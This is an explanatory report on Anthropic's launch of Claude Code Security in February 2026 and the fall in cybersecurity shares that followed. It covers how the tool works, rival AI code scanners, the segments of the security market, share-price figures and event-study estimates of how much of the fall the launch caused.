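# The fall in cybersecurity shares after the launch of Claude Code Security, February 2026

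## What Anthropic launched and what security companies sell

On Friday 20 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a program's source code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and proposes repairs. Shares of cybersecurity companies fell that day and again on Monday 23 February. CrowdStrike closed almost 8% down on the Friday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Most of these companies earn their money from something other than scanning source code. Many analysts and security specialists called the selling premature.

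### How the tool worked at launch

Claude is Anthropic's family of language models, and Claude Code is its programming assistant, which reads, writes and edits code on a developer's instructions. Claude Code Security was a feature added to the web version of Claude Code. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), explains most of how it worked, and SiliconANGLE adds what the user did on screen.

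The user first connected a repository, which stores a program's source code and its history, from the hosting service GitHub and asked for a scan. The model then read the code, working out how the parts of the program interact and following data as it moves between them. It followed the data because many attacks consist only of hostile input. For example, a name typed into a website's search box may pass through functions in several files, each of which can look harmless on its own, before it becomes part of a database command. If none of those functions filters the input, a visitor who types a piece of a command instead of a name can read out the database.

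Before the user saw a finding from the scan, the model re-examined it and tried to prove or disprove it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities* calls this step an "adversarial verification pass". It was meant to reduce false positives, which are alarms about safe code. Anthropic gave no figure for how many false positives the step removed, and a model that checks its own work may well repeat its mistakes.

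The findings that survived appeared in a dashboard with a severity rating, to help teams decide which flaws to fix first, and a confidence rating, which showed how likely each flaw was to be real. Anthropic included the confidence rating because source code alone often does not settle that question. For example, a function that looks open to the internet may sit behind a company firewall. Each finding also came with a plain-language explanation and a "suggest fix" button, which had Claude write a patch, a small change to the code to fix the flaw. A person had to review and approve the patch before it was applied.

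Few people could use Claude Code Security at launch. Anthropic called it a limited research preview, and customers on its Enterprise and Team plans had to apply for access. It offered free and faster access to maintainers of open-source projects, the often unpaid people who look after code that anyone may reuse. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude*, the sign-up page also required testers to agree to scan only code that their company owned and had the rights to scan. This ruled out software licensed from others. As evidence that the method worked, Anthropic cited more than 500 vulnerabilities that its own team had found in open-source code with its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

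The product has changed a good deal since February, so current descriptions do not fit the version launched then. On 30 April, Anthropic shortened the name to Claude Security, opened the tool to all Enterprise customers and added scheduled scans (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). It also named CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, whose shares had fallen in February, among the partners building its Opus 4.7 model into their own products. By the autumn, the tool ran on Claude Mythos, a model line with much stronger hacking ability, and scanned new code as developers added it. Anthropic's *Claude Security* still describes a public beta in which a person must approve every patch.

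### A flaw that matches no rule

Anthropic presented the tool as an advance on static analysis, the automated checking of source code without running it. The industry calls this static application security testing, or SAST. A typical static analysis tool compares code with a database of rules, each describing a known kind of mistake. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a non-profit that works on software security, says that such tools scale well, so a company can run them every night over all its code, and that they reliably find familiar errors such as unfiltered database commands. But according to the guide, they find only a relatively small share of security flaws, raise many false alarms, and do badly on problems of login, access control and the misuse of encryption.

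Access control shows why. The research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and one entry, MITRE's *CWE-862*, contains a short program for a message board whose members can send each other private messages. The program does the following:

1. It takes a username and password, and stops if they are wrong.
2. It takes a message number from the user's request.
3. It fetches the message with that number.
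4. It shows the sender, the subject and the text.

The program never checks whether the logged-in user is the message's addressee. A member can log in with their own account, request message 1042, then 1043, then 1044, and read everyone's messages.

A rule has very little to match here, because the flaw is a missing ownership check, and whether a page needs one depends on what the program is for. The program does check the password, and it encodes the text before displaying it, which guards against another common attack. A rule could flag every page without an ownership check, but it would raise false alarms on the many pages meant for everybody. MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis against this weakness as "Limited", citing both the difficulty with custom permission schemes and the false alarms. It rates manual analysis higher, as "Moderate".

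A language model can use the names in the code. The function that displays the text is called DisplayPrivateMessage, and the message has a "to" field. A person or a model that knows what "private" means can infer that only the addressee should see the message, and notice that the code never checks whether the "to" field matches the username. Adding that one check fixes the error. Anthropic had this type of error in mind when it said that rule-based tools often miss "broken access control" and flaws in business logic. Its later help page, *Use Claude Security*, lists the same mistake in a web shop, where a request for order 123 returns somebody else's order.

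Some rule-based tools are more sophisticated than this contrast suggests. GitHub's CodeQL, discussed below, also follows data through a program. Rules also give the same answer every time, whereas Anthropic tells users of the later version that two scans of identical code can return different results, because the model adapts its analysis to each run. That is a drawback for a company that has to show an auditor what it checked, and one reason to keep running the old scanner alongside the new one.

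### Earlier tools of the same kind

By February 2026, language models had been repairing security flaws commercially for almost two years. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, put Copilot Autofix into public beta in March 2024 and announced its general release on 14 August in *Copilot Autofix for CodeQL code scanning alerts is now generally available* (2024). CodeQL, a static analysis engine, found the flaw and the path the data took to reach it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a fix from that analysis and the surrounding code. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reports that, during the beta, customers' developers who used the automatic fix closed an alert on new code in a median of 28 minutes, compared with an hour and a half by hand. Copilot Autofix sped up repair but did not improve detection. If CodeQL had no query that caught the message board's missing check, GPT-4o was not given the flaw to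 fix.

In 2025, Anthropic had already released tools that used Claude to find security weaknesses. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced a command that had Claude search a codebase for them, including faulty permission checks, and fix them on request. A companion tool reviewed each proposed change to a program and posted any concerns as comments. Both were available to every Claude Code user. The February product mainly made these capabilities easier for a company's security staff to use, adding a dashboard, ratings and an extra round of verification.

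Google DeepMind came next, on 6 October 2025. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) described an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) that looks for the root cause of a flaw and writes a patch. It uses static analysis, debuggers and fuzzing (feeding a program random input until it breaks), and appears from Anthropic's announcement to rely on such conventional methods more than Claude Code Security did. A second model compares the code before and after the change to check that nothing else has stopped working. In six months the team had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before it was submitted. At that point CodeMender was still a research project that outsiders could not use.

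The closest forerunner was Aardvark, which OpenAI announced at the end of that month and offered to selected partners in a private beta. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the tool starts by reading the whole repository and writing a threat model, a description of what the program has to protect and from whom. It then checks each new change against the threat model and searches the repository's history for older flaws. When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated copy where an attack can do no harm, then attaches a patch for a person to review. A sandbox test is stronger evidence than a second reading of the code, and Anthropic's launch announcement mentions nothing like it. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but that figure doesn't measure false alarms.

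Smaller firms were also selling AI code scanning. OWASP's directory of scanners includes Corgea and Almanax, which both advertise AI scanning that finds errors in business logic. So AI code scanning itself cannot have been new to investors on 20 February. After the launch, OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security and widened access on 6 March 2026, and GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) announced in July a version that explores the relevant files and reruns the original scan to confirm that its fix works.

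### The segments of the security market

Listed cybersecurity companies have little in common technically. The easiest way to sort them is by the stage of a program's life at which their products are used. Developers first write source code. A build process then compiles that code into binaries, which are files a computer can run, and bundles them with components from elsewhere. An organisation installs the result, and from then on people use it and attackers probe it.

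| Segment | Listed companies | What the products do | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code scanning and software supply chain | JFrog, GitLab | Check code, third-party components and finished packages; store and release them | Writing and building, mostly before release |
| Endpoint security | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne | Watch laptops and servers and stop attacks in progress | In use |
| Network and cloud access | Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Zscaler, Cloudflare | Inspect and filter traffic between users, offices, websites and cloud services | In use |
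| Identity security | Okta, SailPoint | Control who, or what program, may log in and what they may do | In use |
| Vulnerability management | Tenable | Search installed systems for known flaws and rank them for repair | After installation |

Claude Code Security belongs in the top row, application security. GitLab, a platform on which teams store, review and build code, includes a static analysis tool, but the specialists are companies such as Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an assessment from the Washington think tank CSIS, names these four as the firms whose core business the tool could hit hardest. All four were privately owned in February 2026, so investors would have had trouble finding a pure code-scanning company whose shares they could sell that Friday.

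Of the companies whose shares fell, JFrog was the closest competitor to Claude Code Security, but the overlap is small. Its main product, Artifactory, stores binaries. JFrog's annual report for 2025 estimates that more than 80% of a typical application's binaries come from existing open-source software and only a small part from code the application's own developers wrote. JFrog sells tools for managing those open-source binaries, so it has an interest in the estimate, but the figure does show what its business focuses on. Another product, Xray, checks the stored packages for known flaws, which is called software composition analysis. Source code scanning, which Claude Code Security competes with directly, is one of many features in an optional add-on. Eight days before the launch, JFrog (2026) reported that its core security products had brought in 7% of the year's revenue of $531.8 million,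 or about $37 million.

CrowdStrike works at the other end. Its Falcon platform runs from a single small program installed on each machine, which reports what the machine is doing and can block an attack under way. This is called endpoint detection and response (EDR). The summary of the company's filings in edgar.tools' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* also lists protection for cloud servers and user accounts, log management, and help after a breach. Large security companies commonly sell products in several rows of the table (JFrog also sells a runtime product), so a share price seldom reflects only one segment.

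Tenable is the company most easily confused with a code scanner, because it also sells software that finds vulnerabilities. It now calls itself an "exposure management" company, as in Tenable (2026), but its older core product is Nessus, which scans an organisation's machines for publicly recorded flaws, such as an outdated version of a web server. Claude Code Security looks for flaws that nobody has yet recorded, in code the customer wrote. The two companies' products partly overlap, since Tenable also sells a scanner for web applications.

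Suppose a company runs the message board with the check still missing, and a member starts reading other people's messages. An identity product would allow the login because the account is genuine. To a firewall, a request for message 1043 looks like a request for message 1042, although a product that tracks behaviour might flag a user who requests thousands in a row. Endpoint software would record normal web server activity. Nessus would miss the flaw because there is no public record of flaws in a program the company wrote for itself. To find it, somebody has to read the code or test the application by hand.

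An employee can type a password into a fake login page even if the code is perfect. Claude Code Security has nothing to examine in that case, but the identity product may ask for a second proof of identity, and the endpoint software may catch what the intruder does next. CSIS notes that security failures often come from system configuration, login processes, infrastructure and user behaviour, which a tool that analyses source code cannot observe.

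## Price records: which shares fell and by how much

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, three hours before the US stock exchanges closed. According to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026), security shares began to fall within minutes. They fell again on Monday 23 February, several by more than on Friday. On Tuesday 24 February, only some regained part of the loss.

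Most of the figures below are close-to-close returns, the percentage change from one day's closing price to the next. Friday's return is measured from Thursday's close.

### Friday afternoon

JFrog fell the most, losing 24.94% on Friday, according to Globes' *JFrog tumbles 25% after launch of Claude Code Security* (2026). Strnad's *Why JFrog (FROG) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) places the drop in the afternoon session. No other fall that outlets reported for that day reached 10%. The identity companies SailPoint and Okta lost 9.4% and 9.2%, according to CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic's security tool isn't a killer app*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security tool sends cybersecurity stocks tumbling* gives the same figures and credits them to Bloomberg, so the two articles are probably not independent sources.

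Cloudflare fell 8.05% and CrowdStrike 7.95%, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Claude Code Security Wipes $15B From Cyber Stocks*, which cites an X account called BullTheory. The same list has Zscaler down 5.47% and Palo Alto Networks down 1.52%. Both figures match the daily price records exactly, which supports a source that would be weak on its own. SiliconANGLE also reported a fall of a little over 8% for Cloudflare that evening.

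Palo Alto Networks fell more on Friday afternoon than its closing figure suggests. Benzinga put its fall between the announcement and Tuesday's close at 8.6%. The shares ended Tuesday at $141.67, so they must have stood at about $155 when Anthropic made its announcement, 2.7% above Thursday's close. That is plausible, because Stock Alarm's *PANW* (2026) shows a high of $158.17 on the Friday. From about $155, the shares fell about 4% in three hours to close on Friday at $148.70. The same calculation for CrowdStrike gives a price of about $420 at 1 p.m., near Thursday's close, and an afternoon fall of 7% to 8%. Palo Alto Networks therefore fell about half as much as CrowdStrike that afternoon, whereas the closing figures suggest it fell only a fifth as much.

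### Monday and Tuesday

The selling spread on Monday. Marketlog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. (CRWD)* (2026) shows that CrowdStrike fell to $342.72 during the day and closed at $350.33, down 9.85%. The S&P 500 index of large US companies also fell, by 1.04%, according to Zacks' *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) Dips More Than Broader Market* (2026). Zscaler lost 10.31%, almost twice its Friday fall. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported losses of 12% for both Tenable and Netskope, which inspects traffic between a company's staff and the cloud services they use. JFrog lost a further 7.95%.

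SecurityWeek's *Claude's New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* noted that the shares had split into two groups by Tuesday's close. JFrog rose 7.0%, recovering about a sixth of its two-day loss, and Zscaler rose 4.2%, recovering about a quarter. CrowdStrike traded as high as $360.90 during the day but, according to Marketlog, closed at $350.25, eight cents below Monday's close. Palo Alto Networks lost another 1.71%, its sixth daily fall in a row since 17 February, three days before the launch.

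Okta and SentinelOne may have gained a little on Tuesday. Benzinga reported them down 13% and 6% since the announcement, less than each had lost by Monday evening. Trading on Friday morning, before Benzinga's starting point, could also explain part of the difference.

### The falls by company

The table gives percentage changes, with the companies grouped by the segments described earlier. Varonis and Datadog, which are new here, fit none of those segments. Varonis sells software that tracks who can open a company's files. Datadog's main business is monitoring how well applications and servers run, but it also sells security products.

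| Company | Segment | Fri 20 Feb | Mon 23 Feb | Two-day total | Tue 24 Feb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JFrog | Code and supply chain | −24.94 | −7.95 | −30.9 | +7.02 |
| GitLab | Code and supply chain | −8.72 (from the opening price) | — | — | — |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | −7.95 | −9.85 | −17.0 | −0.02 |
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | −4.35 | over −4 | −8 to −9 | — |
| Okta | Identity | −9.2 | over −6 | about −15 | — |
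| SailPoint | Identity | −9.4 | about −9 | about −18 | — |
| Cloudflare | Network and cloud access | −8.05 | over −9 | −16 to −17 | — |
| Zscaler | Network and cloud access | −5.47 | −10.31 | −15.2 | +4.24 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud access | −1.52 | −3.07 | −4.5 | −1.71 |
| Fortinet | Network and cloud access | — | over −4 | — | — |
| Netskope | Network and cloud access | — | about −12 | — | — |
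| Tenable | Vulnerability management | — | about −12 | — | — |
| Varonis | Data security | −7.68 | — | — | — |
| Datadog | Monitoring | — | about −11 (during trading) | — | — |

The figures with two decimals are the most reliable. Those for Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks come from the daily closes in Fund Library's *Zscaler Inc. (ZS : NSD)* (2026) and *Palo Alto Networks Inc. (PANW : NSD)* (2026). JFrog's Monday and Tuesday returns are calculated from the closes in Stock Alarm's *FROG* (2026) and a Friday close of $37.75 in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* (2026), an analysis by the research and advisory firm Forrester. Globes supplied the Friday figures for SentinelOne and Varonis.

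The rounded Monday figures come from B2B News, except Datadog's, which comes from Reuters. The B2B News figures are a little less certain. They agree with the official closes for CrowdStrike (down nearly 10%) and Palo Alto Networks (down 3%), but they show Zscaler down nearly 10% when it closed 10.31% lower. B2B News may have taken some prices shortly before the close. A dash means none of these sources gives a usable figure. The only figure for GitLab is Forrester's for the Friday.

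The second day's fall applies to an already lower price, so each two-day total is smaller than the sum of the daily falls. A share that falls 8% and then 10% keeps 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828 of its original price, a fall of 17.2% rather than 18%. CrowdStrike kept 0.9205 × 0.9015 = 0.830 of its price, which is the 17.0% fall in the table.

Compounding also makes a recovery look larger than it is, because the percentage gain is measured from a lower price. After losing 30.9% in two days, JFrog needed to rise 45% to return to Thursday's price. It gained 7.0% on Tuesday, which left it 26.1% below that price. Over all three days, Zscaler lost 11.6% and Palo Alto Networks 6.2%, while CrowdStrike was still down 17.0%.

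### Why published figures disagree

Sources report CrowdStrike's fall on the Friday as either 7.3% or almost 8%, and both are correct because they start from different prices. Forrester measured from the opening price of $419.28 to the closing price of $388.60, a fall of 7.32%. Most news reports measured from Thursday's close of about $422, a fall of 7.95%. The two figures for JFrog, 24.6% in Forrester and 24.94% in Globes, differ for the same reason.

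Forrester's figures, which measure the fall from Friday's open, are smaller than the close-to-close figures for all six companies that have both, because all six opened below their Thursday close. Zscaler had already lost 1.2% when trading began, about a fifth of its fall for the day. Anthropic announced the tool three and a half hours later, so this overnight loss cannot be a reaction to the announcement. Forrester's method excludes the overnight move but still includes the morning's trading before the announcement.

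Reported falls for Monday differ because journalists checked prices at different times. Singh, in *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch*, reported for Reuters that CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler were down about 11%. CrowdStrike's low for the day was 11.8% below Friday's close, so Reuters recorded a price near the low, and the shares had recovered slightly by the end of the day. The Korean outlet DigitalToday, citing CNBC, reported falls of 9% for CrowdStrike, 6% for SailPoint and nearly 10% for Netskope. B2B News reported falls of 9% for SailPoint and 12% for Netskope.

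Some later accounts reported these snapshots as final results. CSIS gives Reuters' figures as the outcome for 23 February, so the 11% fall it reports for CrowdStrike is more than a percentage point too large. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, cites Reuters for a 5% fall in Palo Alto Networks. The Reuters report gives 3% for that company and 5% for SentinelOne, so he probably copied the wrong figure.

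Malik (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*, gives falls for the whole week to 20 February: over 10% for Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, 10.8% for SailPoint, and 9.6% for CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. The weekly figure for Palo Alto Networks is a poor measure of the reaction to Claude Code Security, because the company published weak quarterly results that week and lost 6.82% on the Wednesday alone. Only about an eighth of its weekly fall came on the Friday.

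The strangest account is Rallies' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Code Security, Cloudflare Slides as Palo Alto Drops 1.71%*, which presents CrowdStrike's 0.02% fall on Tuesday as part of a sell-off in reaction to the launch.

The CrowdStrike share prices given here will not match current charts, probably because the company has since split its shares four for one. In October, Google Finance showed its lowest price of the past year as $85.68, exactly a quarter of the $342.72 it fell to on 23 February, and its share count had roughly quadrupled. A split divides each share into several, and chart services reduce earlier prices in proportion, so the percentage changes stay the same.

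### The sector funds

The Global X Cybersecurity ETF (exchange-traded fund) holds a basket of cybersecurity shares, so its price is a rough measure of how the sector is doing. It fell 4.9% on the Friday to its lowest level since November 2023, according to CTech. Forrester described it as the lowest close in over two years, which is consistent with that date.

B2B News instead reported that the fund was at a "near three-year low" on the Monday, which would put the last comparable price in the spring of 2023. But AllMind's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model* (2026) reported that the fund fell again in late March, to its lowest close since November 2023. February's closes must therefore have been higher than the March close, which was itself above the November 2023 level, so "near three-year low" is wrong.

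The iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF lost 5% on Monday, according to B2B News. DigitalToday reported a loss of nearly 4%, probably measured at another time during the day.

Benzinga reported on the Tuesday that the First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF had fallen for seven weeks in a row, its longest losing run since 2015. The run must have begun in January, weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Code Security. The fund had fallen only to its level of late April 2025, a much less dramatic low than that of the Global X fund. The two funds hold different shares, so whether a headline reports a multi-year low depends a good deal on which fund the writer picked.

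Trackinsight's *Anthropic Claude security tool pressures cybersecurity ETFs* (2026) found that cybersecurity funds listed in Europe, with about $4.87 billion in assets, had also fallen, by 3.58% in a week and 7.95% since the start of the year. More than half of the year's loss came before that week. Investors had withdrawn a net $118 million over the year, about 2% of the assets.

### How much market value was lost

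The most specific dollar figure reported for the market value lost that Friday is "over $15 billion". Live Bitcoin News took it from the BullTheory account, and it covers only CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The article shows no calculation, but a total is easy to work out by multiplying the fall in each company's share price by its number of shares and adding the results.

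CrowdStrike had about 254.5 million shares, according to the data site Equibles, and each lost about $33.60 on the Friday, for a total loss of $8.5 billion. Based on the share counts in Fund Library, Palo Alto Networks lost $1.9 billion and Zscaler $1.5 billion, which brings the total for the three companies to $11.9 billion. Cloudflare has more than 200 million shares, and each lost about $15.50, which brings the total above $15 billion. The $15 billion figure is therefore sound and, if anything, low, since it also leaves out JFrog, Okta, SailPoint and every other company that fell.

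CSIS wrote, without giving a source, that the launch erased "tens of billions of dollars" of market value. The combined losses over the two days were that large, but this doesn't establish that the launch caused them. The table below uses the same method and includes JFrog, which has 119.6 million shares according to CapEdge's *JFrog Ltd. Profile* (2026).

| Company | Lost on Friday ($bn) | Lost on Monday ($bn) | Two days ($bn) |
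| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 | 9.7 | 18.3 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Zscaler | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| JFrog | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Total | 13.4 | 16.5 | 29.9 |

These four companies alone lost about $30 billion in market value, more of it on the Monday than on the Friday. The share counts date from the weeks and months after the launch, so these figures could be off by a few percent. CrowdStrike lost more than half of the total because it was a far larger company than JFrog or Zscaler and its shares fell much further than those of Palo Alto Networks.

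The "almost $3 billion" in Globes' article on JFrog is the market value the company had lost since the start of 2026, about half of it before the Friday. By Monday evening JFrog was worth $4.16 billion, according to the broker Public's page *JFrog (FROG)* (2026). More than 8 million of its shares changed hands that day, three times the daily average.

### The pattern by segment

JFrog and GitLab sell products that overlap with a code scanner, and most of the other companies do not. JFrog's fall on the Friday fits that difference. GitLab's hardly does. Forrester measured GitLab and several others in the same way, from the opening price, and found these falls:

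| Company | Segment | Fall on Friday, open to close (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JFrog | Code and supply chain | 24.6 |
| GitLab | Code and supply chain | 8.7 |
| Okta | Identity | 8.3 |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | 7.3 |
| Cloudflare | Network and cloud access | 7.1 |
| Zscaler | Network and cloud access | 4.3 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud access | 1.1 |

GitLab, which sells code scanning, and Okta, which does not, fell by almost the same amount.

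JFrog's fall no longer stood out on Monday, when it lost less than CrowdStrike, Zscaler, Cloudflare and SailPoint, none of which competes directly with Claude Code Security. Tenable's 12% fall might reflect its older business of finding vulnerabilities, which sounds like what Claude Code Security does. But Netskope, which filters network traffic, also lost 12%.

Losses also varied widely among companies in the same segment. Over the two days, CrowdStrike lost about twice as much as SentinelOne, its closest rival in endpoint security, and Zscaler lost more than three times as much as Palo Alto Networks. Except for JFrog on the Friday, a company's segment was a poor predictor of how far its shares fell.

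Direct competition doesn't fully explain JFrog's fall either. Before the launch the company was worth about $6.0 billion, or 11 times its annual revenue. Its core security products brought in about $37 million a year, so at the same multiple they were worth about $420 million. If investors had decided those products were worthless, that would account for less than a third of the $1.5 billion in market value the company lost that Friday. Investors may have valued the security products at a higher multiple because they expected them to grow faster. Otherwise they must also have marked down JFrog's main business of storing binaries, which Claude Code Security does not do.

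## Event studies: how much of the fall the launch explains

CrowdStrike lost 17.0% over the Friday and the Monday, but its shares would have moved on those days even without news from Anthropic. An event study is the standard way to estimate how much of a price change a piece of news caused. Researchers use the movement of a benchmark, such as a share index, to predict what a share would have returned without the news, then subtract that prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, measures how strongly investors reacted but does not show whether they were right.

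### The formula

The prediction usually comes from the market model, a straight line that relates the share's past returns to those of the benchmark:

AR = R − (α + β × B)

R is the share's return on a given day, B is the benchmark's return on the same day, and AR is the abnormal return. Beta (β) measures how much the share usually moves when the benchmark moves, so a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to lose 3% when the benchmark loses 2%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the benchmark does not move, and is normally tiny. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, which is the days around the news.

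Researchers estimate alpha and beta from an earlier period so the event does not distort them. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies shares that became eligible for certain indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each event. For the launch on 20 February 2026, that period would end on 7 January, before the software sell-off began later that month.

### CrowdStrike against two benchmarks

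The share-trading platform Lightyear gave CrowdStrike's beta as 1.09 on 26 January (*CrowdStrike Holdings*, 2026). Platforms normally calculate beta against the whole stock market, so this figure suits a comparison with the S&P 500. Alpha can be set to zero, because even a share that beats the market by 25% a year has an alpha of only about 0.1% a day.

The S&P 500 rose 0.694% on the Friday, according to the closing figures in the news service Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). On the Monday it fell 1.039%, according to the same service's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day. CrowdStrike's abnormal returns were therefore:

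- Friday: −7.95 − (1.09 × 0.694) = −8.71%
- Monday: −9.85 − (1.09 × −1.039) = −8.72%

The other benchmark is the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV). It holds 110 companies and tracks an index of US and Canadian software shares, according to Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)*. The fund lost 1.3% on the Friday and 4.7% on the Monday. Data sites seldom publish a share's beta against a sector fund, so the simplest approach is to assume a beta of 1 and subtract the fund's return from CrowdStrike's.

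| Benchmark | Beta | Fri 20 Feb (%) | Mon 23 Feb (%) | Sum (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (actual return) | — | −7.95 | −9.85 | −17.80 |
| S&P 500 | 1.09 | −8.71 | −8.72 | −17.43 |
| Software fund | 1 (assumed) | −6.65 | −5.15 | −11.80 |

The actual returns sum to −17.80% rather than the compounded −17.0% because event studies simply add the daily figures.

Almost the whole fall is abnormal when measured against the S&P 500, and about two-thirds of it is when measured against other software shares. Neither figure isolates the effect of the launch. The S&P 500 figure includes any fall caused by wider worries about AI. The software figure leaves out part of the launch's effect if the launch frightened holders of software shares in general. IGV, the software benchmark, also holds CrowdStrike and other security companies, whose losses lower it slightly.

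The estimate also depends on the assumed beta. The fund lost 6.0% over the two days, so CrowdStrike's cumulative abnormal return against it, in percent, is −17.80 + 6.0β. A beta of 0.5 gives −14.8%, and a beta of 1.5 gives −8.8%. Most of that difference comes from the Monday, when the fund fell much further.

For other companies the benchmark can change the answer even more. The same subtraction, again with a beta of 1, gives these abnormal returns:

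| Company | Fri 20 Feb (%) | Mon 23 Feb (%) | Sum (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JFrog | −23.64 | −3.25 | −26.89 |
| CrowdStrike | −6.65 | −5.15 | −11.80 |
| Zscaler | −4.17 | −5.61 | −9.78 |
| Palo Alto Networks | −0.22 | +1.63 | +1.41 |

Palo Alto Networks did slightly better than the average software share. But daily returns understate its reaction because its shares had risen on Friday morning.

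### How unusual the falls were

CrowdStrike's falls on Friday and Monday were unusual, but not extraordinary for such a volatile share. NYU Stern V-Lab's *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc Asy. Power MEM Volatility Analysis* (2026) forecast that the share's volatility on 19 February would be 54.97% a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 3.5%. Friday's fall was 2.3 times that size and Monday's 2.8 times.

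CrowdStrike had already lost about 9% in a single day on 5 February, 15 days before the launch, according to Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026). In the same records, option prices on 19 February implied a move of 16.4% over the following 30 days, and the shares then fell by slightly more than that in two trading days. Implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices, barely rose on Friday 20 February, from 56.7% to 58.3%, then jumped to 66.8% on the Monday.

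### The other news

The fall on 5 February came during a sell-off across the software industry. On 2 February, Anthropic had announced a plug-in for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that could review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) reported that technology shares lost $285 billion in market value within 24 hours. Information Age reported that the S&P 500's software and services index fell about 8% in a week and had lost around $1 trillion since 28 January. Malik noted that by the weekend after the Claude Code Security launch, IGV was down 25% for the year, compared with 0.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Holders of security shares had therefore seen several weeks of AI-related selling before the launch.

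Before trading began on Friday, the US government reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 1.4% in the fourth quarter, less than half the rate forecasters expected, and that inflation was slightly higher than forecast. Shortly after the market opened, the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's main tariffs. The ruling lifted shares in several sectors. Trump responded with a plan for a 10% tariff on imports from all countries.

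By Monday morning he had raised the planned tariff to 15%. Tension between the United States and Iran also weighed on prices, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). But the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before it fell, which suggests that the tariff news alone did not cause the day's losses. Early that afternoon, Sosnick's *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026), written for Interactive Brokers, reported that traders were pointing to a paper by Citrini Research. The Citrini paper described a scenario in which AI agents disrupt many industries, starting with software sold by subscription. American Express lost 7.2% that day over research about AI-driven job losses.

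IBM's shares fell 13.13% on Monday 23 February, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could speed up the modernisation of COBOL, an old programming language still used on IBM mainframes in banks, insurers and governments. Anthropic argued that AI could do the slow work of exploring and analysing old code, so that projects would take "quarters instead of years", according to Quinn in *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*. Anthropic had also scheduled an event for business customers on Tuesday 24 February. Some investors may have sold on Monday in case it brought another announcement, though daily prices cannot confirm that.

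### Why Friday afternoon is cleaner evidence

Security shares began to fall within minutes of the 1 p.m. announcement on the Friday, while the broad market rose. Briefing.com's 11:30 a.m. *Stock Market Update* (2026) put the S&P 500 at 6,881.38, and the index closed 0.4% above that level, at 6,909.50. The economic data and the court ruling were hours old when the selling began. Trump's 10% tariff plan may have come closer to 1 p.m., but it is hard to see why a tariff would have hurt CrowdStrike and Okta while the index gained.

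There was no such moment on Monday. Investors had had the weekend to think about the launch, and they were also reacting to the new tariff, the Citrini scenario and the news about IBM. Many companies that sell no security products fell about as far as CrowdStrike. The investment firm KKR lost 8.89%, the bank Capital One 8.84% and the advertising technology company AppLovin 9.1%.

The sector funds show the same pattern. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF lost 4.9% on the Friday, 3.6 percentage points more than IGV. On the Monday, the iShares Cybersecurity and Tech ETF lost about 5%, almost the same as IGV's 4.7%. The comparison is rough because the two security funds hold different shares, but it suggests that investors singled out security companies on the Friday and mostly sold them along with other software on the Monday. CrowdStrike and Zscaler were exceptions, each losing about twice as much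 as IGV on the Monday.

The launch probably explains most of CrowdStrike's fall on Friday, or roughly six to nine percentage points. It may also explain some of Monday's fall, but daily prices cannot show how much.

### How long a window to use

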